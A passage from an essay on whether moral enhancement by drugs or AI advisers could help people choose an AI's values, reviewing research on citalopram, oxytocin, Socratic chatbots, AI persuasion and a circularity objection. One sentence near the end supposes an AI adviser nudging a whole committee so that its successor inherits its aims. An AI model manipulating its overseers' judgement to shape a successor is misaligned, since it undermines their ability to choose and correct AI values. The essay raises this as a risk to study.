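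But a pause that began today and lasted until the first enhanced people grew up would last 20 years. On these numbers, ordinary researchers need only ten, so the enhanced people would be unnecessary. Enhancement matters more if safety work is much harder. If it needed 100 years instead of 40, ordinary researchers would need a pause of more than 70 years. If enhancement doubled both speeds from year 20, the pause would still have to last more than 45 years, and governments would have to keep an agreement for longer than the Cold War lasted.

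The pause would also have to be effective. Suppose safety work needs ten more years at double speed, and AI development would need five without a pause. If secret AI research continued at half that rate throughout the pause, the two would again finish at the same time, after ten years. Enhancement might make secret research more common, because it helps most with basic work, which is also the easiest to hide.

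In the example, the two kinds of work are separate, but a safe AI may require most of the same discoveries as a dangerous one, plus further work. If so, developers will be able to build the dangerous system first however fast everybody works, and the outcome will depend on whether they wait until they can build the safe one. Greater intelligence would shorten the wait, but it would make people more willing to wait only if it also brought the judgement and motives that IQ does not measure.

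## What moral enhancement would change, and by what standard

Moral enhancement would act directly on the judgement and motives that IQ doesn't measure. Writers disagree about what to change, and some of their proposals would improve a person's conduct more than her moral views. Her views matter more for value specification, because an AI would adopt her opinions rather than her habits.

An invented case makes the proposals easier to compare. A health official must decide how an AI system that distributes medicines worldwide should weigh the lives of her compatriots against those of foreigners. She is honest and wants to do well, but she feels some aversion to foreigners, knows little about other countries and has never examined her moral views closely.

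### Four accounts of what to improve

Douglas proposes weakening "counter-moral emotions", which are either plainly bad motives or emotions that obstruct good ones. His two examples are impulsive aggression and a strong aversion to certain racial groups. Philosophers disagree about whether the best motive is correct reasoning or a feeling such as sympathy, but racial aversion interferes with both. It can bias someone trying to weigh people's claims fairly and stop her from sympathising with the people she dislikes. Even followers of Immanuel Kant, who put reason at the centre of morality, could therefore welcome the change, according to *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement*.

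Weakening the aversion would remove one distortion from the official's judgement, so it could help her choose an AI's values. She would still need to work out how much priority, if any, her compatriots deserve. Douglas's definition also covers only motives, and Schaefer (2014) considers this too narrow in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*. He imagines a woman so severely depressed that her racist beliefs don't motivate her to treat anyone differently. Those beliefs would still matter a great deal if someone asked her what an AI should value.

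Persson and Savulescu, who fear that it is much easier to cause great harm than great benefit, would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice. A more altruistic official would be less likely to give the AI aims that served her own career. But the sense of justice, as *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* describes their view, is a desire to do what one already thinks is just. If the official thinks it just to put her compatriots first, strengthening that desire would make her act on that opinion more consistently. This part of their proposal would therefore improve her conduct by her own standards without changing her views. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu say that effective moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning, so they do not expect better motives to be enough on their own.

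The bioethicist John Harris thinks that moral enhancement should come mostly through reasoning. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010), he says that ethical expertise is knowing the good, which is different from being good at doing it. He trusts upbringing, education and cognitive enhancement that improves general abilities. He thinks racial aversion probably rests on false beliefs and careless generalisation, which evidence and logic can correct, and doubts that it is a brute reaction like a fear of spiders. Persson and Savulescu cite research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, as a by-product of mental machinery for detecting alliances. Harris answers that everybody has this machinery but only a minority are virulent racists, and that education, public disapproval and legislation have greatly reduced racism in a century.

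Douglas defends direct methods in his reply, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Both men could be partly right, because someone can give up a false belief about a group and still feel the unease that came with it.

Harris's account suits value specification well, because it aims at knowledge of what is good. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) deny that cognitive enhancement is enough by itself. Their objection is strong if the purpose is to stop people from using terrible weapons, but weaker if an AI will be the one acting. But Harris also says that the main problem with racism is behaviour, since people can learn to be ashamed of their prejudices and not act on them. The official can be polite to every foreigner she meets and still give their lives too little weight when she sets the AI's aims. It is also uncertain how far better reasoning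 would correct her, given evidence that able people defend their existing opinions as one-sidedly as anyone else.

Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, want to improve the way people arrive at moral judgements. They adapt a 1951 description of the "competent judge" by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls put intelligence first, in the sense that IQ tests measure. Schaefer and Savulescu reject this, because skill with numbers, for example, has no clear connection with most moral reasoning, and they keep only the ability to reason logically. Their list has six capacities:

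| Capacity | What it would mean for the official |
|---|---|
| Logical competence | She notices when her opinions contradict one another. |
| Conceptual understanding | She works out what she means by "priority" and how far the idea extends. |
| Empirical competence | She learns which diseases kill people, where, and what the medicines can do. |
| Openness to revision | She changes her mind when she meets an objection she cannot answer. |
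| Empathetic understanding | She can imagine what an illness is like for a family in a country she has never visited. |
| Bias avoidance | She keeps irrelevant considerations out of her decision. |

All six would help with value specification, though they would do less for conduct.

### A drug that makes harm seem worse

The best-known biological evidence concerns citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Molly Crockett and colleagues tested its effect on moral judgement in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). The study had 24 healthy volunteers, according to a summary from NEJM. Each volunteer took citalopram, atomoxetine (which acts on a different brain chemical) and a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

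The volunteers then judged dilemmas such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that citalopram made people less likely to approve of harming one person to save many. The effect appeared only in dilemmas that described the harm vividly enough to stir emotion, and it came almost entirely from volunteers who scored high on a test of empathy. Dividing 24 people by their empathy scores leaves very small groups, so the finding about empathy is particularly uncertain.

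Crockett and colleagues also used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. People on citalopram turned down fewer unfair offers, although they judged the offers just as unfair. They could have become kinder, since refusing an offer costs the other player money, but they could equally have become less willing to stand up for fairness.

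Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin makes people draw back from whatever seems unpleasant, including an imagined act of violence. If so, its effect on moral judgments could depend on how the question is worded. They describe research in which a bad mood made people less likely to say that harming one person to save many was permissible. But when researchers asked whether it was permissible not to harm the one, people in a bad mood were again more likely to say no. The study tested moods, not citalopram. If the drug works in the same way, a committee that took it might forbid an AI to harm one person to save many, or forbid it to refrain, depending on how the question was worded.

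Answers to imaginary dilemmas are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) therefore used real money and real electric shocks. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. Each volunteer made 172 choices between options with different amounts of money and different numbers of mildly painful shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried it out.

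The researchers described each person's choices with a number called κ, which measures how much the person minds causing pain. Leaving out an adjustment for the extra weight people give to losses, the value of accepting more shocks for more money is:

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

In an invented example, someone could earn £5 by giving a stranger ten more shocks. With a κ of 0.25, the value is 3.75 − 2.5, or 1.25, so she would usually accept. With a κ of 0.4, it is 3 − 4, or −1, so she would usually refuse. The full model correctly predicted 84 per cent of the volunteers' choices.

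People on the placebo needed an average payment of 44 pence for each shock they gave a stranger, and people on citalopram needed 73 pence. But the drug also raised the payment they needed for each shock to themselves, from 35 pence to 60. In both groups, people needed about a fifth to a quarter more to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Citalopram therefore seems to have made pain in general matter more to people, without making them more altruistic.

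In a companion experiment, 86 other volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine levels in the brain. Levodopa reduced the extra concern for strangers, so that people no longer clearly put a stranger's pain above their own. Both experiments used single doses, so they can't show what months of treatment would do to people's values.

### More concern, and for whom

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in reproduction and social bonding, once looked like a simple way to increase altruism. In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), the psychologist Carsten De Dreu and colleagues describe five placebo-controlled experiments on men. Two measured the men's automatic associations with their own group and with outsiders. Another measured how readily they credited each group with emotions that only humans have. The last two posed dilemmas in which the men could sacrifice one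 person to save a larger number, and the researchers varied whether that person belonged to the men's own group. Oxytocin made the men favour their own group more and, to a lesser extent, view outsiders more negatively.

The evidence that oxytocin makes people favour their own group is better than the evidence that it lowers their opinion of outsiders. In three earlier experiments, De Dreu found that oxytocin increased trust within a group without increasing hatred of outsiders, as *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* reports. A review, *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, concludes that the hormone makes people like their own group more without changing how they feel about others. *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites two more encouraging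 studies, one in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders in pain and another in which it increased cooperation with both groups when they were not competing.

Oxytocin could make the official's decision worse for foreigners even without making her hostile to them. Suppose she gives each compatriot's life a weight of 1 and each foreigner's life a weight of 0.8. If a shipment of medicine could save either 100 compatriots or 130 foreigners, the weighted totals are 100 and 104, so she sends it abroad. Now suppose oxytocin raises the weight for compatriots to 1.2 and leaves the weight for foreigners unchanged. The totals become 120 and 104, so she keeps the medicine at home. She cares more about other people than before, but her decision saves 30 fewer of them. The weights are invented, but the same thing can happen with any treatment that increases concern for some people more than for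 others.

Psychedelic drugs have attracted interest because their effects may last longer. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, a favourable account from 2017, reports that psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", produced lasting increases in altruism and in the personality trait of openness, and that people still reported some of these changes 14 months later. There is less evidence about moral judgement than about personality and conduct. In a small placebo-controlled trial from the same year, Thomas Pokorny and colleagues found that psilocybin increased emotional empathy but did not change people's answers to moral dilemmas.

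In *Moral Psychopharmacology Needs Moral Inquiry* (2021), Langlitz, Dyck and colleagues ask whether psychedelics put people in touch with the values they already have or push them towards particular ones, such as liberal and anti-authoritarian views. Neither effect would clearly help the official. If the drugs strengthen existing values, they might strengthen her partiality too. If they push people towards liberal views, whoever prescribes them has decided in advance that those views are better.

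### The value problem

The citalopram result shows why measurements alone cannot settle whether a drug is a moral enhancement. A utilitarian will say that five lives outweigh one and that the drug made the volunteers' judgement worse. A Kantian, who holds that nobody may use another person merely as a means, will say that pushing the man was always wrong and that the drug improved their judgement.

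The utilitarian could want police officers to take the drug, because people who hate causing harm usually do less of it, but not want anyone drafting rules for an AI to take it. The Kantian could object that the volunteers reached the right answer for the wrong reason, since stronger revulsion is not an argument. So even people who share a moral theory might disagree about whether the drug enhanced anyone.

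Choosing a moral enhancement already requires a standard of moral improvement. Suppose eleven people are deciding whether an AI may ever cause one death to prevent five, and six of them want to allow it. They all take citalopram, one of the six changes her mind, and the vote goes the other way. Researchers could show experimentally that the drug caused the change, but not that the AI now had a better rule. Someone would still have to decide which judgement is morally better, which is the value problem.

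The enhancement argument faces a regress. It assumes that people as they are cannot settle an AI's values well enough, yet the same people would have to choose the moral enhancement and so decide what counts as better values. If their standard is good enough for that, it may be good enough to guide the AI, and if it isn't, they may choose the wrong enhancement. They could ask morally enhanced people to choose for them, but somebody unenhanced must have decided how to enhance those people. Schaefer and Savulescu notice the same regress in any attempt to identify reliable moral judges by checking whether their answers are right, because someone has to confirm that the checker is reliable.

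The regress is less damaging when nearly everyone agrees on what would be better. Harris and the bioethicist Sarah Chan cited Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner over Detroit, to argue against raising serotonin. They asked whether he would have done it if he had been averse to harming people. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the citalopram dilemmas involved harm to innocent people, often with no agreed solution, whereas virtually everyone thinks Schuringa did the right thing. The other passengers were afraid; they didn't think it would be wrong to stop the bomber. If a drug did make people unwilling to stop a bomber, both utilitarians and Kantians could call that a moral loss.

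Douglas relies on agreement of this kind. He admits that people disagree about which motives are good, and that this depends on a person's role, since a judge may need legal reasoning where a parent needs love. But he expects every plausible moral theory to condemn some emotions in some circumstances. Recognising that racial hatred is bad takes much less moral knowledge than writing a complete set of values for an AI. Unenhanced people could start with such cases and make only the changes they agree on.

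They would probably have to stop well before the official's question. Most people can agree that she should not hate foreigners, but they disagree about whether she may give her compatriots' lives any extra weight, which is what the AI needs to know. Some of this disagreement may be reasonable, and people may also disagree about which parts of the mind belong to morality. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher Nicholas Agar's warning that this could prevent any agreement that a proposed enhancer improves morality.

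### Improving the reasoning and leaving the conclusions open

Schaefer's answer to the value problem is to stop aiming at particular conclusions. Schaefer defines a direct moral enhancement as one designed to bring a person's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right, such as a drug to make the official value all lives equally. An indirect moral enhancement is designed to make her more likely to reach the right view, whatever that is. Schaefer objects to the direct kind, partly because the enhancer could be mistaken and partly because it bypasses people's own reasoning. He concludes that ordinary, non-moral education is among the best moral enhancers available.

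The six capacities in *Procedural Moral Enhancement* are meant to work indirectly. One advantage of this approach is that an examiner can test whether someone spots a contradiction or knows the facts about malaria without first deciding what is morally right. Schaefer and Savulescu also argue that many moral disputes depend on matters of logic or fact. For instance, people who argue about how serious a problem racism is mostly agree that it is bad but disagree about how common and how harmful it is. If the official believed that medicines go to waste in poor countries, learning otherwise could change her decision without anyone telling her what to value.

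Better reasoning can also lead someone with bad starting points further astray. Schaefer and Savulescu discuss Huck Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. On one reading, Huck believes that he ought to hand Jim back to his owner, and only his sympathy stops him. If Huck had been more logical and more willing to act on what he thought the reasons favored, he might have turned Jim in.

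They reply that the other capacities would help him. Greater knowledge would undermine racist claims about natural inferiority, and empathy would show him what Jim had to lose. They add that a person who gives up one of two conflicting opinions has at least abandoned a set of views that could not all be true. Unless people systematically give up the true opinion, becoming consistent should make them more reliable.

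The last step, from more consistent opinions to more accurate ones, holds only if the person is already more likely than not to drop the false opinion. Suppose Huck believes both that he ought to return Jim and that he ought to help him, and exactly one of these opinions is true. Half of his opinions are then true. If he drops one by tossing a coin, he is equally likely to be entirely right or entirely wrong, so on average the share of true opinions is still one half. If he has a probability *p* of dropping the false one, the average share becomes *p*, which is an improvement only if *p* is greater than ½.

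Schaefer and Savulescu think it is hard to justify the view that people systematically choose wrongly, particularly once they have learned to avoid bias. But Huck grew up among people who all told him that slavery was right, which could easily make him trust the false opinion more. The coin toss also shows a danger in making decisions more consistent. Huck's inconsistency makes him hesitate and leaves him time to think again, and without it he may act on the wrong principle with a clear conscience.

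Some of the six capacities are more neutral than others. Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as taking account of factors irrelevant to a moral judgement, which requires a view about what is relevant. They accept that this is a moral assumption but consider it a modest one, because it leaves the final judgement open. For anyone who objects, they offer a narrower definition, under which a factor biases people only if they themselves consider it irrelevant. A racist who sincerely thinks that race matters would then have no racial bias to correct. Schaefer and Savulescu regard such people as rare, and point out that most racism today comes from people who accept that race should not influence them.

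Their own example of a disputed case is whether favouring one's fellow citizens is a bias or a fair priority, which is the question the official must decide. On the wider definition, someone has to answer it before teaching her to avoid bias. On the narrower one, the training will only make her follow the answer she already gives. So the procedure would help her with nearly everything except the central moral disagreement.

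Empathy isn't completely neutral either. Schaefer and Savulescu prefer it to sympathy because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, and not every moral theory makes that the aim. But someone who believes that criminals deserve to suffer may think that a judge who vividly imagines a prisoner's misery will give a distorted sentence. Schaefer and Savulescu could answer that the judge should imagine the victim's experience as well. That seems right, though a judge who empathizes with everyone concerned still has to decide how much each person's suffering should count.

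The indirect approach therefore shortens the regress but doesn't end it. People who disagree about morality can agree that knowledge, logic and imagination are useful, even if they can't agree that citalopram is. The approach also makes moral enhancement much more like education. Schaefer and Savulescu think that biological methods could in principle improve many of the capacities, but that they need much more research before they are usable. In the meantime, they recommend measures such as teaching logic in schools and choosing jurors partly for their empathy. Schaefer suggests that one of the best ways to make people morally better may be to make them better philosophers. But professional philosophers changed their answers with the order of the questions in the experiments, which suggests that people would still have some serious weaknesses.

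### How partial improvements can go wrong

Most treatments change only one part of a person's moral psychology. Agar argued in 2015 that this makes biomedical moral enhancement dangerous. Moral judgement depends on several abilities and emotions working together, and a drug or genetic change would predictably strengthen some more than others. People who improve through long reflection tend to adjust these abilities and emotions together. Agar expects unbalanced enhancement to make people worse at moral reasoning. For example, a judge with greatly increased sympathy but an ordinary sense of fairness might be lenient with every defendant who wept in front of her and forget the absent victims.

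Citalopram gives his argument a little support, because it made people both more reluctant to cause harm and less inclined to reject unfair offers. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* adds that improving one mental function may impair another, that the same drug can affect people differently, and that some functions work best at a moderate dose. But citalopram is a common antidepressant, and the many people who take it daily have not become noticeably bad at moral reasoning, so small imbalances may be harmless. Ordinary life also produces them, as when a new parent suddenly cares about one child far more than about any other. Larger changes are more dangerous, though, and a change would probably have to be fairly large to matter for value specification.

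Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, makes a similar argument about cooperation. Persson and Savulescu want people to cooperate better because problems such as climate change and nuclear weapons require agreement between large groups. But Fabiano argues that human cooperation is fragile because people cooperate partly by favouring their own side. If everybody took a drug that made individuals much more cooperative, each group might become more united and more willing to fight the others. The oxytocin experiments show how this could start, though nobody has tested such a drug on whole societies. A national committee that took the drug might work well together and agree on an AI that served the nation at everyone else's expense.

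Fabiano nevertheless supports moral enhancement if a suitable framework guides it. He recommends some form of virtue theory, which concerns the traits that make up a good character, and wants any programme to keep those traits in balance. This answers Agar's worry in principle. A virtue such as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness, so increasing a trait is an improvement only up to a point. But unenhanced people would have to supply the standard of good character needed to decide where that point lies, or how much loyalty to trade for how much impartiality.

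Such a mistake might also be hard for the enhanced person to notice. Fabiano warns that changes to motivation can reinforce themselves and become irreversible, because people use their current motives to decide what to become next. If the official took a drug that made loyalty to her country seem more important, she would use her new standard to judge whether it had improved her, and might well say yes. She might also ask for a higher dose. Her satisfaction would be poor evidence that the change was good, because she would probably be just as satisfied if it was bad.

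A programme could take sensible precautions, such as leaving some members of a committee unenhanced or starting with drugs that wear off before considering permanent genetic changes. The official could make her decision once with the drug and once without it. If the answers agreed, she would have a little more reason to trust them. If they differed, she would at least know that the drug had affected her decision, but she would still have to choose between the two answers, either on the drug or off it, before giving the AI an aim that nobody could revise.

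## AI systems as aids to moral reasoning

An artificial moral adviser would work on a person's reasoning without altering her brain. The main proposals differ in who supplies the values and who gives the verdict. To compare them, suppose an official has to decide how an AI that will manage a country's farms should weigh animal suffering against human convenience. The AI could keep hens in cages, so that eggs are cheap and always in the shops, or in roomy barns, so that eggs cost more and sometimes run out.

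### An adviser that applies the user's own values

In 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an adviser that begins by asking the user what she cares about. Klincewicz quotes the details in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016). The user assigns a weight from 0 to 1 to each value on a list, such as fairness, legality or helping others. The system scores each option on each value, from −1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. It then adjusts the scores by the weights, most simply by multiplying each score by its weight and adding up the results, and recommends the best option.

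Suppose the official gives convenience a weight of 0.6 and animal suffering 0.5. Cages score 1 for convenience and −1 for animals, while barns score −0.5 and 0.5:

cages: 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.1

barns: 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05

The adviser recommends cages. If the official had given animals a weight of 0.7, cages would have scored −0.1 and barns 0.05, and the adviser would have recommended barns. The arithmetic is correct, but the recommendation depends on the weights, and she needed help choosing those. Savulescu and Maslen's list, which they don't claim is complete, has no entry for animals. It includes not harming others, so whoever decides whether hens count as "others" may settle the choice between cages and barns before the official sees the list.

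Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe a more active version that could work out a user's principles from her answers about particular cases and gather facts she has no time to look for, such as how a restaurant's suppliers treat their animals. They expect she will find some of its answers hard to accept, and they see this as a benefit. A utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give away half her income might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. Similarly, the official might change her weights once she saw what they meant for millions of hens.

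An adviser that applied any user's values would also serve a psychopath, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a panel of moral experts build in some basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. Almost everyone would accept such limits for the treatment of people, but people disagree about whether they should apply to farm animals. Giubilini and Savulescu also admit that the user would judge the adviser's answers by the same criteria she gave it, so her agreement is not independent evidence that the adviser is right.

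Klincewicz objects that the adviser would inherit its user's prejudices. He imagines John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John has given fairness the maximum weight, but he thinks Chinese people don't really count, so he ignores the advice to report the officer. Likewise, someone could give preventing suffering a weight of 1 and still believe that what hens feel doesn't matter.

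Klincewicz would prefer a system that argues, answering moral questions with a definite yes or no and giving reasons from theories such as utilitarianism or Kantianism. He hopes it would persuade people whom a human could not, partly because people sometimes trust automated systems more than they should. That might work on John, but undue trust would help a bad argument as much as a good one.

### A machine that people obey

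A more radical proposal is for people to do whatever the AI system decides. Its designers would choose a moral theory for it or train it on the public's moral judgements, and it would apply these without fatigue or favouritism.

An official deciding whether to allow cages for hens might consult a machine. A utilitarian machine would compare the hens' suffering with the benefit to shoppers. A machine that enforced rights might forbid cages however much money they saved, but only if its designers had decided that hens have rights. The official could hardly choose between these machines without taking a view on the moral status of hens.

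Obedience would also make mistakes harder to correct. If a slaveholding society had built such a machine from its own moral opinions, the machine's advice would have supported slavery, and people who had stopped arguing about morality would have had little reason to replace it. The proposal also only moves the decision to the people who design the machine, without improving the official's judgement.

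### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020 that an AI should imitate Socrates by questioning people about their opinions. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, consider this the most promising design. The user states her view first, and the assistant responds without giving a verdict. It checks her view against the evidence, asks what her terms mean, points out contradictions and tells her about objections from moral philosophy. It might also warn her that she is too tired to decide well.

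The official might begin by saying that cages are acceptable because hens barely feel pain. The assistant would ask for her evidence and show her the research. If she then said that human convenience always comes first, it would ask whether she would keep dogs in the same conditions. She might give up her principle. If she instead decided that dogs are different because people love them, the assistant would ask whether she was concerned about the dogs or their owners.

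Landes and colleagues compare telling a friend that it is raining with pointing at the window. If she looks, she no longer has to rely on anyone's honesty. They want AI moral advisers to work like the pointing finger, so that users understand the reasons and keep that understanding when the machine is off. The comparison works well for facts about hens but less well for deciding whether to put hens or shoppers first, because two people can look at the same facts and still disagree.

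There seems to be no controlled trial of a Socratic moral assistant. *Promise, Mimicry, and Surveillance*, an article on medical education, warns that a language model can ask fluent, Socratic-sounding questions without improving anyone's reasoning, and that teachers may mistake students' satisfaction for learning. In *Bridging ancient wisdom and cognitive engagement*, reading and a chatbot that taught moral philosophy both improved people's understanding of the concepts more than passive exposure did. Neither paper shows that people made better moral judgements.

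### Experiments on moral advice

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. The researchers then showed these answers to American adults who had to judge a trolley dilemma. They recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later say what the advice was and who had given it. Excluding inattentive participants may have made the advice's influence look larger than it would be among ordinary users.

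In the version about pushing a stranger off a bridge, 63 per cent of the people who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push him, compared with 25 per cent of those who read its argument against. But across the whole experiment, 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without any advice.

The same researchers later tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, report an experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 people. Some read the advice with its argument, and others read only the sentence that told them what was right. The table gives the percentage in each group who thought it right to push the stranger:

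| Named source of the advice | With an argument? | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77 | 23 |

The arguments made no detectable difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing an unpleasant choice welcome any advice that gets them out of it. An official who had studied farming for months might be less suggestible than someone with five minutes to think about a stranger on a bridge. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their decisions about as much as an expert's, but it had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions.

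An AI can also help a group deliberate without giving advice. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each write down an opinion. The system drafts several statements for the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one likely to have the most support. The members criticise it and the system revises it. In a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views often moved closer together afterwards. Such a system might help a committee agree on how hens should be treated, but people can agree on a statement because it is vague, and the hens affected by the decision cannot take part.

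### Better judgement or only different judgement

Two trials from 2026 tested whether a chatbot's moral leanings influence its users. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason from overall consequences. A group of 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, then made each judgement themselves. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

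In half of the dilemmas, harming someone did more good than harm. In the other half it did not, so both moral theories would reject it. The standard method converts people's answers into two scores:

utilitarian score = share of unjustified harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

rule-based score = share of beneficial harms rejected ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

Someone who rejects nine of the ten unjustified harms and six of the ten beneficial ones has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a rule-based score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86. If she later rejects only three of the beneficial harms, her utilitarian score doubles to 0.6 and her rule-based score falls to 0.75.

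After the discussions, people who had used the rule-based chatbot had rule-based scores 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group's, and people who had used the utilitarian chatbot had utilitarian scores 0.98 higher. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Some of this may be memory, because the dilemmas were the same each time.

Lyu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 274 Americans, some of whom used no chatbot. The chatbots again moved people's scores. The researchers then asked about 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been told to discuss. By their estimate, the increase in rule-based thinking made people less willing to vote for all 11, including mandatory vaccination and restrictions on guns. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear effect of this kind. These estimates depend on a statistical model of how one change leads to another, so they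 are less certain than the changes in scores.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. Among the 26 people it pushed towards stricter views, the average rating for those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and reached 4.7 two weeks later. Among the 47 people who returned for the follow-up, ratings that it tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed for acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

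The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Ratings in the neutral condition already averaged about 5.5, so they had less room to drift, and this could explain the difference between the conditions. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed away from the middle would have been a better test. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that nobody noticed the attempt to influence them, but asking participants directly would have been better evidence.

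These trials show that a language model can shift moral judgements, but not that it can improve them. The value problem applies to advice as much as to drugs, so a utilitarian and a Kantian would disagree about which group in the first trial had improved. Researchers could avoid that dispute by testing for something more neutral, such as whether people who used an assistant contradicted themselves less or were less influenced by the order of the questions.

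### Telling help from persuasion

AI systems can now argue more persuasively than people who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral, randomly chosen members of the public moved participants 4.7 points towards the policy, elite debaters (four of them world champions) moved them 8.3 points, and AI moved them about 13. In a later experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

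The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching.

These experiments concerned political attitudes, but they raise a difficulty for anyone who consults an AI about morals. A person who changes her mind because of a fact she didn't know has been both persuaded and helped. What separates help from mere persuasion is whether the influence depends on the conclusion being well supported. Other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI can talk people both out of conspiracy theories and into them, and either could feel like learning something to the person being persuaded.

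The official could look for evidence outside her own feelings. She could ask the same system to argue the other side in a fresh conversation. If it moved her 13 points towards cages in one conversation and 13 points towards barns in the other, her views would depend more on which side it was told to argue than on the evidence. She could also limit it to short replies and have someone else check its facts. But a system could mislead her with true statements alone, by telling her everything about the hens' injuries and nothing about families who depend on cheap eggs.

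### When the adviser's leanings enter the specification

The circularity objection applies this worry to people who are choosing values for an AI. It has four premises:

1. The people who specify an AI's values use an AI adviser to improve their judgement.
2. The adviser has moral leanings that nobody has shown to be right by an independent standard.
3. Using the adviser moves people's judgement towards those leanings.
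4. They write the resulting judgement into the specification.

The new AI's values therefore come partly from the old AI that advised people on the specification. People's approval of the specification is also weak evidence that it is good, because the old AI influenced their approval too.

Some evidence supports the second and third premises. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* cites research in which language models had moral biases that reflected existing social norms. Lyu and colleagues' experiments support the claim that users move towards a chatbot's leanings, though the researchers gave their chatbots stronger leanings than a commercial adviser would probably have.

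In the hen example, even a modest influence could change the decision. Suppose the adviser's leaning is to give animal suffering a weight of 0.9, and a conversation moves the official 30 per cent of the way there from her own weight of 0.5. She ends up at 0.62, which is more than the 0.6 she gives convenience, so she now chooses barns over cages. An adviser with a leaning of 0.1 would move someone who started at 0.7 down to 0.52, and that person would choose cages. Both people might sincerely say they had thought it through for themselves.

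Teachers, newspapers and friends also influence an official's values, and people don't usually think she should avoid them for that reason. But she will have had many teachers who disagreed with one another, whereas a single AI adviser could push every member of a committee in the same direction in the same week. A system with aims of its own might even do so to get a successor that shared them.

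One reply is to consult several AI systems. If their errors are unrelated, averaging their advice cancels much of the error. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* systems, as a fraction of one system's error, is:

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

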